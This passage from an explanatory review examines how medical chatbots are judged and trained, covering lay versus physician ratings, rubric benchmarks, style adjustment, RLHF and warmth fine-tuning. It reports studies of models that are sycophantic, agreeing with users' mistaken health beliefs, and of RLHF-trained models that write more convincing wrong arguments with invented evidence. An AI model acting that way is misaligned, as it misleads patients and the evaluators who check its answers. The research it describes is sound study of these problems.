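The physicians clearly preferred ChatGPT, while the lay participants trusted all three models about equally. Their trust ratings put the models in the same order as the physicians' accuracy ratings, but the gap between first and last was 0.15 points, compared with 0.54. By the same method as above, a ChatGPT answer would beat a Gemini answer about 66% of the time on the physicians' accuracy ratings and 54% of the time on lay trust. (This relies on standard deviations worked out from the published confidence intervals.)

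Afolabi and colleagues conclude that lay people rated the models as comparably good, but this holds only for trust. The lay participants rated the models clearly differently on actionability, meaning whether the advice gave steps they could take, and on ease of understanding. They ranked ChatGPT first and Gemini last on actionability, as the physicians did, but ranked the models in the opposite order on ease of understanding. A company using lay ratings to choose a model would therefore have picked ChatGPT or Gemini depending on which of these questions it asked.

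The trust question may have encouraged people to judge style. The instructions defined trustworthiness as whether an answer "sound[s] reliable and believable", which a wrong answer can easily do.

For each model, Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether lay readers and physicians gave high ratings on the same questions. The correlation between lay trust and medical accuracy was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.12 for Claude and 0.03 for ChatGPT. For ChatGPT, lay trust was more closely associated with physicians' ratings of logical consistency (0.50) than with accuracy. For Gemini, it was about as closely associated with consistency (0.45) as with accuracy. Perhaps lay readers notice when an argument is logically consistent, even if they can't check its facts.

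With only 30 questions per model, these figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.33 to 0.39 for ChatGPT's correlation of 0.03 and from 0.14 to 0.71 for Gemini's 0.47, so the two models may not differ. Afolabi and colleagues calculated 45 such correlations and found eight statistically significant, where about two would be expected by chance alone.

Noise in the ratings also weakens correlations. Each panel's average ratings had a reliability of about 0.5, on a scale where 1 means no noise. If that figure applies to every question in the survey, even perfect agreement between the two groups' underlying opinions would produce a correlation of only about 0.5. Gemini's 0.47 would then be close to the maximum, but the other two correlations would still be low.

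The prompt specified concise plain text without lists, so the study provides little evidence about formatting. Claude's answers were also limited to 300 tokens (word fragments), which may have lowered its completeness score. The ranking of the three models therefore may not match what users of the ordinary apps would see.

### Popularity in OpenAI's store

Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026), in *Do No Harm?*, looked for signs that people avoid inaccurate medical chatbots in everyday use. OpenAI runs a store where outside developers offer customised versions of ChatGPT. In January 2026 the researchers found 6,233 medical chatbots there and tested 1,500 of them, including the 1,000 with the most conversations.

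Among those 1,000, the number of conversations was almost uncorrelated with four automated measures of hallucination (correlations from −0.03 to 0.01), as were the numbers of positive and negative reviews (from −0.04 to 0.07). Ogundoyin and colleagues conclude that users rarely recognise or penalise clinical errors.

With 1,000 chatbots, sampling error could mask only a small correlation, but the measures are weak. The researchers gave each chatbot the same exam-style case five times, so each score covers only one case. For one measure, another AI system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged factual accuracy and other qualities. Human reviewers agreed with the automated scoring at least 90% of the time in a check of 300 chatbots, so this measure may be adequate for that one case. But the average score was 0.92 out of 1, which left few differences for users to respond to. Five chatbots that refused to give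 medical advice scored zero, although a refusal contains no false information.

Two other measures compare the chatbot's answer with the text of the case rather than with the correct diagnosis, so a wrong diagnosis in the right medical vocabulary could score well. The fourth measures the model's uncertainty about its words, which can be low even when the answer is wrong.

User ratings are also scarce. About 91% of the medical chatbots had none, and 536 of the 573 with ratings averaged four stars or more. The analysis used the number of positive and negative reviews instead of the average rating, and both numbers mostly reflect how many people use a chatbot. The correlation with the number of conversations was 0.9999 for positive reviews and 0.97 for negative ones. A better test would compare the share of positive reviews among chatbots with many reviews.

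Ogundoyin and colleagues also claim that less reliable chatbots often received more positive feedback. The correlation behind this claim is −0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. The audit is a good reason not to treat popularity as a sign of accuracy, but it does not show that users failed to notice errors.

### Rubrics written by physicians

Researchers can ask physicians to list in advance what a good answer should and should not contain, instead of asking people which answer they prefer. This list is called a rubric. The best-known test that uses rubrics is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a paper about a similar Chinese test.

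Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, give two examples. An answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. The score for a conversation is:

score = points from all criteria met / total of the positive points available

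Suppose a rubric has three good points, worth 7, 5 and 3, and one dangerous error worth −8. An answer that makes the first two good points scores 12/15, or 80%. If it also makes the error, it scores (12 − 8)/15, or 27%.

An AI system, GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Agnoli and colleagues compared its decisions with physicians' on 3,000 examples, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71, and physicians compared with one another scored 0.68. GPT-4.1 therefore agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another, though neither level of agreement is high. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that disagreement among physicians limits how well any grader can score.

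Rubrics can reveal omissions, which lay voters have little chance of noticing. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench questions to test the AI summaries that Google places above its search results. The summaries earned 54% of the points for accuracy but only 22% of those for completeness. For some questions, the physicians who wrote the rubrics had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, and 22% of the summaries for those questions contained it. However, the physicians wrote their criteria for chatbot conversations, which may have put short search summaries at a disadvantage.

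When points are added up, an answer with a dangerous error can still get 27%, as in the example above, and enough good points elsewhere could hide the error in a system's average. *ClinConsensus* uses 30 criteria per case and gives no credit to an answer that meets too few of them. This prevents thin answers from collecting partial credit, but an answer that meets enough criteria could still contain a dangerous error. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because physicians chose the criteria and their weights without a transparent rationale or a formal link to the strength of the medical evidence. *GAPS* instead generates rubrics from clinical guidelines.

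HealthBench also no longer separates current models well. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that ranks medical AI systems, tested eight models on it and left it out for this reason. The project instead used a successor, HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases built around clinicians' questions. HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for answer length because length can influence automated grading, so rubrics do not entirely avoid the problem of style.

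*InclusionMed* also scored the models by type of skill, and a high score for communication did not guarantee a high score for safety. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 78 out of 100 for patient communication and 36 for safety and ethics, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 70 and 59. Someone who judged the two models only on communication would choose the one with the lower safety score. Each of these scores covers only part of the 525 cases, so small differences mean little, but the safety gap between these two models is large. The index includes no test designed mainly for patients and the public, so its ranking is better evidence of which system helps a doctor than of which helps a patient at home.

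### Adjusting votes for style

Style control keeps the votes but tries to remove the effect of presentation. It adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB + g × d)))

Here d is the difference between the two answers in some feature, such as length, and g is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. A computer can estimate g together with the scores because the same two systems' answers sometimes differ a lot in length and sometimes hardly at all. According to *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the adjusted scores estimate what people would prefer if every system had the same style. The paper also found that length mattered more than headings, lists or other formatting. Arena.ai, a large arena, has shown style-controlled rankings by default since May 2025.

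In the worked example, perfect style control would remove B's 0.30 advantage from style. A would then lead by 0.10 and win about 52% of the votes, so the ranking would be correct. But style control cannot make up for voters' lack of medical knowledge. If voters gave accuracy no weight, removing the effect of style would leave the two systems tied.

When Zilinskas and colleagues controlled for formatting in Compar:IA's rankings, one heavily formatted model fell from 3rd place to 24th, and a more concise one rose from 45th to 27th. After they also controlled for length and language, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places.

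Adjusting the rankings for style did not make them agree better with tests of ability. The raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The correlation fell to 0.70 after controlling for formatting, and to 0.64 after also controlling for length and language. The first drop is small enough to be chance, and the tests cover general ability, not medicine. Still, the result offers no evidence that controlling for style makes a ranking reflect accuracy better.

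One reason may be that style and quality overlap. A longer answer may contain more padding, or it may include a warning that a shorter one left out. If readers prefer it because of the warning, controlling for length removes credit for part of what makes the answer good. Zilinskas and colleagues say that votes alone cannot separate these explanations, and they recommend publishing both rankings. Separating the explanations would take an experiment that changes the presentation but not the content.

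In *MedArena* (2026), 305 clinicians compared answers to medical questions. Adjusting for style (length, headings, lists, bold text and citations) moved the top models only slightly in the ranking. The paper takes this as a sign that the ranking mainly reflects clinical usefulness. That is plausible, since clinicians can judge more than presentation. But the adjustment covers only features that a computer can count, so it would miss a reassuring or confident tone.

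### The case for lay ratings

Lay people have one clear advantage over physicians as judges because they know whether they understood an answer. In the study by Afolabi and colleagues, ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and more complete tended to be harder for lay participants to understand (correlations of −0.37 and −0.38). If this holds more widely, a company that relied only on physicians' ratings might choose a system whose advice many patients cannot understand.

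Companies ask physicians to judge communication. OpenAI had a panel of physicians review 3,500 responses for communication, accuracy and completeness, and the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's responses above those written by other physicians. OpenAI's announcement includes no patient ratings. A physician can guess whether a patient would understand a term, but asking the patient would be more reliable.

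Physicians are also imperfect judges of accuracy, since they often disagree with one another. Choosing better graders would probably not help much. When Borgohain and Mariathas left out the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading habits, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Physicians may also mark answers down because an AI wrote them, as the side experiment by Shekar and colleagues suggested.

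In Afolabi and colleagues' study, the lay panel was about as consistent as the physician panel (reliability of 0.50 and 0.49), but it had twice as many members. Adjusted for panel size, reliability was about 0.09 for a single lay person and 0.16 for a single physician. Lay people may also agree because they respond to the same pleasant tone, so their consistency doesn't show that their ratings are accurate.

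A sensible approach is to have physicians judge each answer's accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm without knowing its source, and to have lay people judge whether it is clear and whether they know what to do next. This is also practical, because physicians' time is expensive and lay ratings are easier to collect in large numbers.

Someone still has to decide how to combine the two sets of ratings, and data can't determine how much weight each should get. Suppose a company takes a weighted average of the physicians' accuracy ratings and the lay ratings for ease of understanding in Afolabi and colleagues' study. ChatGPT leads Gemini by 0.54 points on accuracy and trails by 0.37 on ease, so it has the higher average only if accuracy gets more than about 41% of the weight.

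A company could avoid some of this difficulty by setting a minimum standard. It would first reject any system that physicians find too inaccurate or too harmful, then rank the rest by how well lay people understand their answers. A clear style could no longer compensate for dangerous advice, although someone would still have to decide how much harm is too much.

The lay part of the test also needs more than a rating, because people can feel they have understood an answer when they have not, especially if it reads smoothly. Researchers could ask them to explain the answer's advice in their own words, including when to seek help, and then compare their explanations with the text.

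## Does training a model to please readers make its medical answers less accurate?

It can, but nobody has shown that it happens when models are trained on lay people's ratings of medical answers. Companies use ratings to train models as well as to rank them, so an error that raters miss can affect a model's later answers. In one large study, training a model to sound warm increased its medical errors, but according to a later paper, the training itself was more responsible than the warmth. Neither study used lay people's ratings to train a model.

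### How ratings become a reward

Developers usually train a model to please readers through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first compare pairs of answers. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer, usually with the same Bradley-Terry formula that arenas use for rankings. The LLM then writes answers to many questions, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how much this training changes the LLM.

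*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things: whether an answer is correct, whether people with limited time approve of it, and how a reward model that imitates their approval scores it. Developers want correct answers, but only the reward model's scores are used in training. The reward model doesn't learn to lower the score for a wrong dose if raters don't notice the error, and it learns to raise the score for a reassuring opening if raters like it, regardless of what follows.

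This does not always make a model less accurate. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of the training, in which

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose an LLM answers a question correctly 80% of the time, so the odds of a correct answer are 4 to 1. The trust ratings in Shekar and colleagues' study suggested that a high-accuracy answer would outscore a low-accuracy one about 56% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.56/0.44) = 0.24. If β is 5:

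new odds = 4 × exp(5 × 0.24) = 13.3, or 93% correct

Even raters who miss many errors can therefore improve a model. A preference for warm answers would not change this if those answers were no more likely than others to be wrong.

The result reverses when the wrong answer is the more pleasing one. Suppose the user believes that antibiotics cure colds, and that agreeing with them adds 0.30 to the reward. The correct answer now scores 0.06 less than the wrong one:

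β = 5: new odds = 4 × exp(−0.3) = 3.0, or 75% correct

β = 20: new odds = 4 × exp(−1.2) = 1.2, or 55% correct

The more a model is trained to please readers, the less accurate its medical answers become. The effect also depends on how often the model was wrong before this training, because a model that almost never gives the wrong answer has few errors for the training to amplify.

### Agreeing with the user

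Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with a user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score sycophantic answers above corrections, using general-knowledge questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

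The researchers then had an LLM write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. This made sycophancy more common on the questions where agreement scored higher and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The reward models gave true answers higher scores on most questions, so they had learned a good deal about accuracy from human ratings. The share of questions where they do this could be quite different in health, where raters know less.

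Raters may reward agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, but they did not test this. If they are right, training models on patients' ratings of the answers they receive would be risky. Many of the people in Bangalore who preferred the overprescribing chatbot would presumably have given a lower rating to an answer that did not recommend antibiotics.

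A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The update included several changes, one of which was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

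Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the update was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the user data were good. The account does not separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the effects of the other changes, and it includes no measurements of medical accuracy.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen and colleagues tested directly whether RLHF makes errors harder for people to catch. In one task, an LLM read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, an LLM wrote short programs. The researchers paid 35 experienced readers to judge the arguments and 10 programming students to judge the programs, using outputs from before and after RLHF. The readers had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage, while the students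 had ten minutes for each program.

The reward for the questions came from a model trained either on votes from a public arena or on people's judgments of similar arguments. The reward for the programs came from two simple automatic tests that imitated the students' own checks.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
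| Questions, arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training the model to please readers hardly changed the accuracy of its answers. Before training, its arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. Afterwards they were more consistent, and the invented evidence in them was more believable.

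The judges also became worse at telling right from wrong. With the reward based on arena votes, their overall error rate rose from 40.8% to 48.2%. If about half of the answers were correct both before and after training, the changes in approval and error rate imply that judges accepted about 17 points more of the wrong answers and only 2 points more of the correct ones. (The table shows a larger increase because its last two columns cover only questions that the LLM got wrong both times.)

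However, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious faults in the training. The code cut passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens to about 480. In 86% to 88% of cases, the shortened text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The LLM therefore usually had to guess. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could judge only how plausible the argument sounded.

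Chandna and colleagues repeated the training based on arena votes, but used the full passages, a newer LLM and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they reintroduced the faults that left text missing but kept the other changes, the LLM did little better than guessing, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human judges or retest the other two rewards. They accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that the original experiment shows how large the effect is in normal practice.

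The faults make the experiment less realistic, but it still has some relevance to medicine. A lay person rating a medical answer is much like a reward model without the passage, since neither can check the facts. But an LLM answering a health question often has the relevant knowledge, whereas the one in the experiment usually lacked the text it needed. Lay ratings are therefore less likely to produce a model that can only guess persuasively.

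### Training models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a more pleasing style leads to more errors. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies to sound like a caring friend without changing the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations, meaning they trained the finished models further to imitate these examples. The training didn't use ratings, so the study measures how warmth affects a model but doesn't show what raters reward.

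Each model answered questions about general knowledge and conspiracy theories, questions that invite common misconceptions, and 500 medical exam questions from the MedQA collection. For the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the researchers reworded the MedQA questions to sound like everyday requests, changing "A 15-year-old boy presents with" to "My brother, a 15-year-old". The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o graded the answers.

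Warm models made more errors on all four tests. The increase averaged 7.4 percentage points and was largest on MedQA, at 8.6 points. The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points must therefore describe particular models and conditions. The increase also depended on what the user had added to the question.

| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
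| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| A mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These figures pool all four tests, so the effect of sadness on medical questions alone could be larger or smaller. In a health example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary under the same title (2026), most models confirm that coughing to stop a heart attack is a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response" and entertain the idea.

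Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks on whether fine-tuning had simply damaged the models:

- On multiple-choice tests of broad knowledge and on mathematics problems, warm models did about as well as the originals. The exception was the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.
- Warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.
- Warm answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
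- Three of the models also learned from a "cold" version of the same conversations, with concise and neutral replies. Their error rates changed by between 3 points up and 13 points down, and stayed below those of the warm models.

The cold models provide the best evidence that warmth matters, because they went through nearly the same training as the warm models. They are not a perfect control, since being direct and concise may itself improve accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that human raters may have taught models to favour warmth over correctness, and that fine-tuning then strengthens this preference, but they did not test this explanation.

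### Is warmth to blame?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that empathy is mostly not to blame when a model's answers become less accurate. They first tested prompts, which are easier to change than training. A prompt adds instructions to a conversation without changing the model, so removing the prompt restores the old behaviour. Fine-tuning changes the model's internal settings and can affect answers that have nothing to do with tone.

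They tried eight prompts on two models. Four formed a scale from no emotional language to extreme empathy. For a fifth, "global warmth", they used the caring-friend instructions from Ibrahim and colleagues' study, and they wrote the other three as alternatives. "Selective empathy" told the model to save warmth for emotional topics, "accuracy first" told it to put correctness above tone, and "guardrailed warmth" told it not to agree with false claims. The table gives the share of 500 multiple-choice MedQA questions that each model answered correctly.

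| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 75.6% | 55.0% |
| Light empathy | 76.2% | 56.0% |
| Moderate empathy | 75.2% | 53.0% |
| Extreme empathy | 74.4% | 51.6% |
| Global warmth | 73.2% | 42.6% |
| Selective empathy | 76.2% | 61.8% |
| Accuracy first | 76.6% | 58.6% |
| Guardrailed warmth | 76.6% | 61.4% |

Global warmth lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 2.4 points, which could easily be chance with 500 questions. It lowered the accuracy of Llama, a much weaker model, by 12.4 points, which is far too large a drop to be chance. Global warmth also cut Llama's score on a separate test of medical reasoning from 43% to 22%, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose slightly.

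Llama's drop doesn't fit well with the paper's argument that training is the root cause, because a prompt involves no training. Warmth alone doesn't explain the drop either, since the extreme-empathy prompt made Llama's counselling replies just as empathetic but lowered its MedQA score by only 3.4 points. Something else in the global warmth prompt, such as its length or casual style, may have been hard for a small model to handle.

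The main evidence that training a model to please readers makes its medical answers less accurate comes from fine-tuning experiments. Shi and colleagues trained three small models on 15,870 conversations of the kind Ibrahim and colleagues had used, in either a warm version or the original wording. On average, MedQA accuracy fell by 5.3 points with the warm version and 5.0 with the original. Training on these conversations therefore caused nearly all of the loss, whatever their tone. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch between long, casual chats and short factual test questions.

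They propose training on examples that resemble the tasks a model will face, with a tone suited to each: direct for mathematics, firm for mistaken claims, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Such training caused much less damage overall. On MedQA, however, all three models did worse when trained with varied tones than when trained to be warm throughout. The varied tones mainly reduced sycophancy, and only slightly. Llama, the model that improved most, still sided with the user more than 90% of the time.

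### Do the two papers conflict?

The two teams disagree about what causes the errors, but their experiments differ enough that both sets of results could be right. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control on three models larger than those Shi and colleagues used, with about a tenth as many conversations. Fine-tuning damages small models more easily, as results from their smallest model suggest, and more training does more damage. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, this general damage could have hidden a modest effect of warmth.

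The medical tests also differed. Shi and colleagues had the models choose from a list of answers, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had them write their own. When Ibrahim and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, most of their warm models also did as well as the originals. Warmth may leave a model's knowledge intact but change the answers it writes for a worried person, and patients usually read answers of this kind.

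The sycophancy results are even harder to compare. Shi and colleagues used opinion questions about philosophy, politics and language research, many of which have no correct answer, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues used mistaken factual beliefs, which produced some of their largest effects. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to factual questions, medical reasoning scores fell in five of six models. The score fell most for the original Llama, which sometimes directed people to crisis support instead of answering, and fell less for the warm version of Llama. This does not fit the idea that warmth makes a model more prone to error when a user is distressed, but these questions contained no mistaken beliefs.

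The reply is good evidence that a drop in accuracy after warm fine-tuning is not entirely due to warmth, but it does not show that warmth is harmless when a user is upset and wrong about the facts.

### What nobody has tested in medicine

No published experiment seems to have trained a model on lay people's ratings of medical answers and found that its medical answers got worse, although several have tested parts of this process.

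Some developers already train medical models on preferences about tone. *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The preferred answers were soothing rewrites of doctors' replies, and the rejected answers were the originals. Such pairs teach a model to soothe but give it little information about whether the advice is right.

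A model can also learn the style of the preferred answers instead of their medical content, even when those answers are correct. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, a 2026 paper on models that interpret medical images, found that direct preference optimization (DPO) taught a model to copy the length of the reference answers without making it more accurate. The preferences did not come from lay raters, and accuracy did not decline.

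Other results suggest that such training does not always make medical answers less accurate. In *Empathy by Design* (2025), DPO for healthcare conversations raised automated scores for factual consistency by about 7% to 10% and made the language slightly simpler. Shi and colleagues also trained one model with a reward based mainly on empathy, as judged by another AI system. Its medical accuracy hardly changed, with its MedQA score going from 61% to 63% and its medical reasoning score from 36% to 35%. Its recall of general facts fell by 6 points. This was a single run with a small model, and the reward included a smaller term for qualities such as accuracy.

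Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of one model on the same medical questions, one with lay ratings and the other with physicians' ratings. Physicians who did not know which copy had written each answer would then grade the answers from both. The questions would need to include mistaken beliefs, because pleasing the reader conflicts most with being right when the reader is wrong. New lay readers should also judge the answers, to show whether any remaining errors had become harder to notice.

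Even if accuracy clearly declined in such a test, it might not decline in current chatbots. OpenAI describes combining rewards for correctness, helpfulness and safety with a reward for answers that users like. The effect of lay ratings on a real product therefore depends on how much weight they get and whether the other rewards penalize the errors that lay people miss.

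## Do people act on wrong answers, and how much harm follows?

Many people say they follow health advice from chatbots, and some of that advice is wrong. But no study seems to have tracked patients to measure how often a wrong answer leaves them worse off. Researchers have instead studied individual steps between error and harm. In the largest experiment on decisions, people often made mistakes even when the chatbot had given them the right information.

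### From error to harm

A wrong answer harms someone only if four things happen. The answer contains a serious error, the reader misses it, the reader acts on it, and the action does damage. The chance of harm from one answer is therefore a product:

chance of harm = chance of a serious error × chance that the reader misses it × chance that the reader acts × chance that acting does damage

The table follows 100,000 answers through these steps. The percentages are illustrative and do not describe any real chatbot.

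| Step | Chance | Answers remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The answer contains a serious error | 2% | 2,000 |
| The reader misses it | 60% | 1,200 |
| The reader acts on it | 50% | 600 |
| Acting does damage | 5% | 30 |

In this example, 3 answers in 10,000 lead to harm. Halving any of the four chances halves the harm, so helping readers notice errors could prevent as much harm as making errors half as common.

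A small chance can still produce many cases. OpenAI reports that over 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, according to *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in the journal *eClinicalMedicine*. Suppose that a chatbot once had 50 million such users a week, each receiving one answer, and that 2% of its answers contained a serious error. It now has 230 million users and an error rate of 0.5%. If the other three chances stay the same:

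before: 50 million × 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 15,000 people harmed a week

after: 230 million × 0.005 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 17,250 people harmed a week

Each answer is four times safer, but more people come to harm because use has grown faster than errors have fallen.

Each later probability in the product must apply to the errors that got through the earlier steps. Suppose half of serious errors are blatant and half are subtle. Readers miss 10% of the blatant errors and act on 20% of those they miss, while they miss 90% of the subtle errors and act on 80% of those. Multiplying the simple averages (50% × 50%) suggests that people miss and act on 25% of serious errors, but the true figure is 37%. A survey of how often people follow chatbot advice in general could therefore understate how often they follow errors they missed.

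### Chatbots alone and chatbots with people

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what people decide after consulting a chatbot. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 UK adults each worked through one or two of ten medical scenarios, imagining they were the patient at home. The underlying conditions ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain).

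Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the best course of action for each, out of five options from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might involve. Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions that influenced their choice.

Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most turned to a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

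| Model | Named a relevant condition when alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the best disposition when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while participants using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right disposition (the level of care to seek) in 56.3% of cases, compared with fewer than 44.2% for participants using them.

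The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users did, so the chatbots neither improved nor measurably worsened these participants' decisions about where to seek care. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies a success rate of up to about 48%. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

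Some of the errors in disposition came from the models themselves. A participant who gave GPT-4o every detail and followed its advice exactly would still have chosen the wrong disposition about a third of the time.

### What went wrong in the conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see where the conversations went wrong. They found that models gave wrong advice, users left out information, and users did not use correct advice. Only the first problem required users to notice that an answer was wrong, which is the skill the earlier experiments measured.

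In two conversations, the model first gave a correct answer, then added incorrect ones after the user gave more detail. In two others, its answers focused on a single unimportant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. The study's haemorrhage scenario also produced the opposite advice about similar headaches that Bean described to Riddle.

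Participants did little to filter out the models' wrong suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Participants' final answers named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the list. Participants would have done nearly as well by choosing at random from the models' suggestions. Some did catch errors. One steered a conversation away from a mistake, and another held back a symptom to test the model's suggestions against it.

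In 16 of the 30 conversations, the user's first message left out some of the information the model needed, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Rereading the answer more sceptically would not necessarily help these users, who may not know that a symptom they left out matters.

Participants also left correct advice unused. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but participants included one in only about a third of their final answers. They therefore seem to have left out the relevant condition in at least roughly half of the cases where a model mentioned one. The comparison does not show why, but some may have read the right suggestion and judged it less likely than another. More scepticism could lead people to reject more correct advice.

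As in Shekar and colleagues' study, participants only imagined being ill. The three models are also old, and newer ones may handle the scenarios better. Higher medical exam scores would not show this, because Bean and colleagues found that exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models. LLMs playing patients in place of the participants also gave misleadingly good results, identifying relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases.

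### Do newer chatbots ask for what is missing?

Doctors deal with missing information by asking questions. Newer models can do this too, but often give advice first.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tells ChatGPT that they are throwing up and may have food poisoning. The chatbot recommended small sips of fluid, bland food and rest, listed warning signs, and only then asked about other medical conditions. If the person has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, the vomiting could be a sign of diabetic ketoacidosis, which is an emergency. Someone who stopped reading after the advice about food would miss the question that could have brought their diabetes to light.

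In July 2026 the researchers tried four such openings on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of 12 first replies, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers told the models to ask questions first, none of the first replies did this. Even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication in its first reply. The test cannot show how common the problem is, because it used only four scenarios, chosen to expose the problem, and ran each one once per model and condition.

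A larger test had a similar result. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on a held-out part of a set of 500 cases, in which a patient reveals information in up to three stages. At each stage, the right response was to ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend a routine appointment or recommend urgent care. When the models should have asked for more information, they did so only 33.5% of the time, even when instructed to be brief, safe and action-oriented. Another LLM, GPT-5.5, sorted the replies into these four categories. Replies that mix self-care, warnings and questions are hard to classify, but they are also hard for patients to follow.

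Chatbots seem to diagnose more accurately when they ask questions. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) studied 13,917 people who described their own symptoms to a Google chatbot in the Fitbit app. Participants were randomly assigned to an ordinary chat or to one of four versions that sought more information before giving a final diagnosis. Those four versions were about 28% more accurate on average than the ordinary chat, though the researchers could check accuracy only for people who later reported a diagnosis from a clinician.

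### How often do chatbots get health questions wrong?

Published error rates range from a few per cent to more than half, largely because researchers ask different questions and count different things as errors. No single error rate can therefore serve as the starting point for estimating harm.

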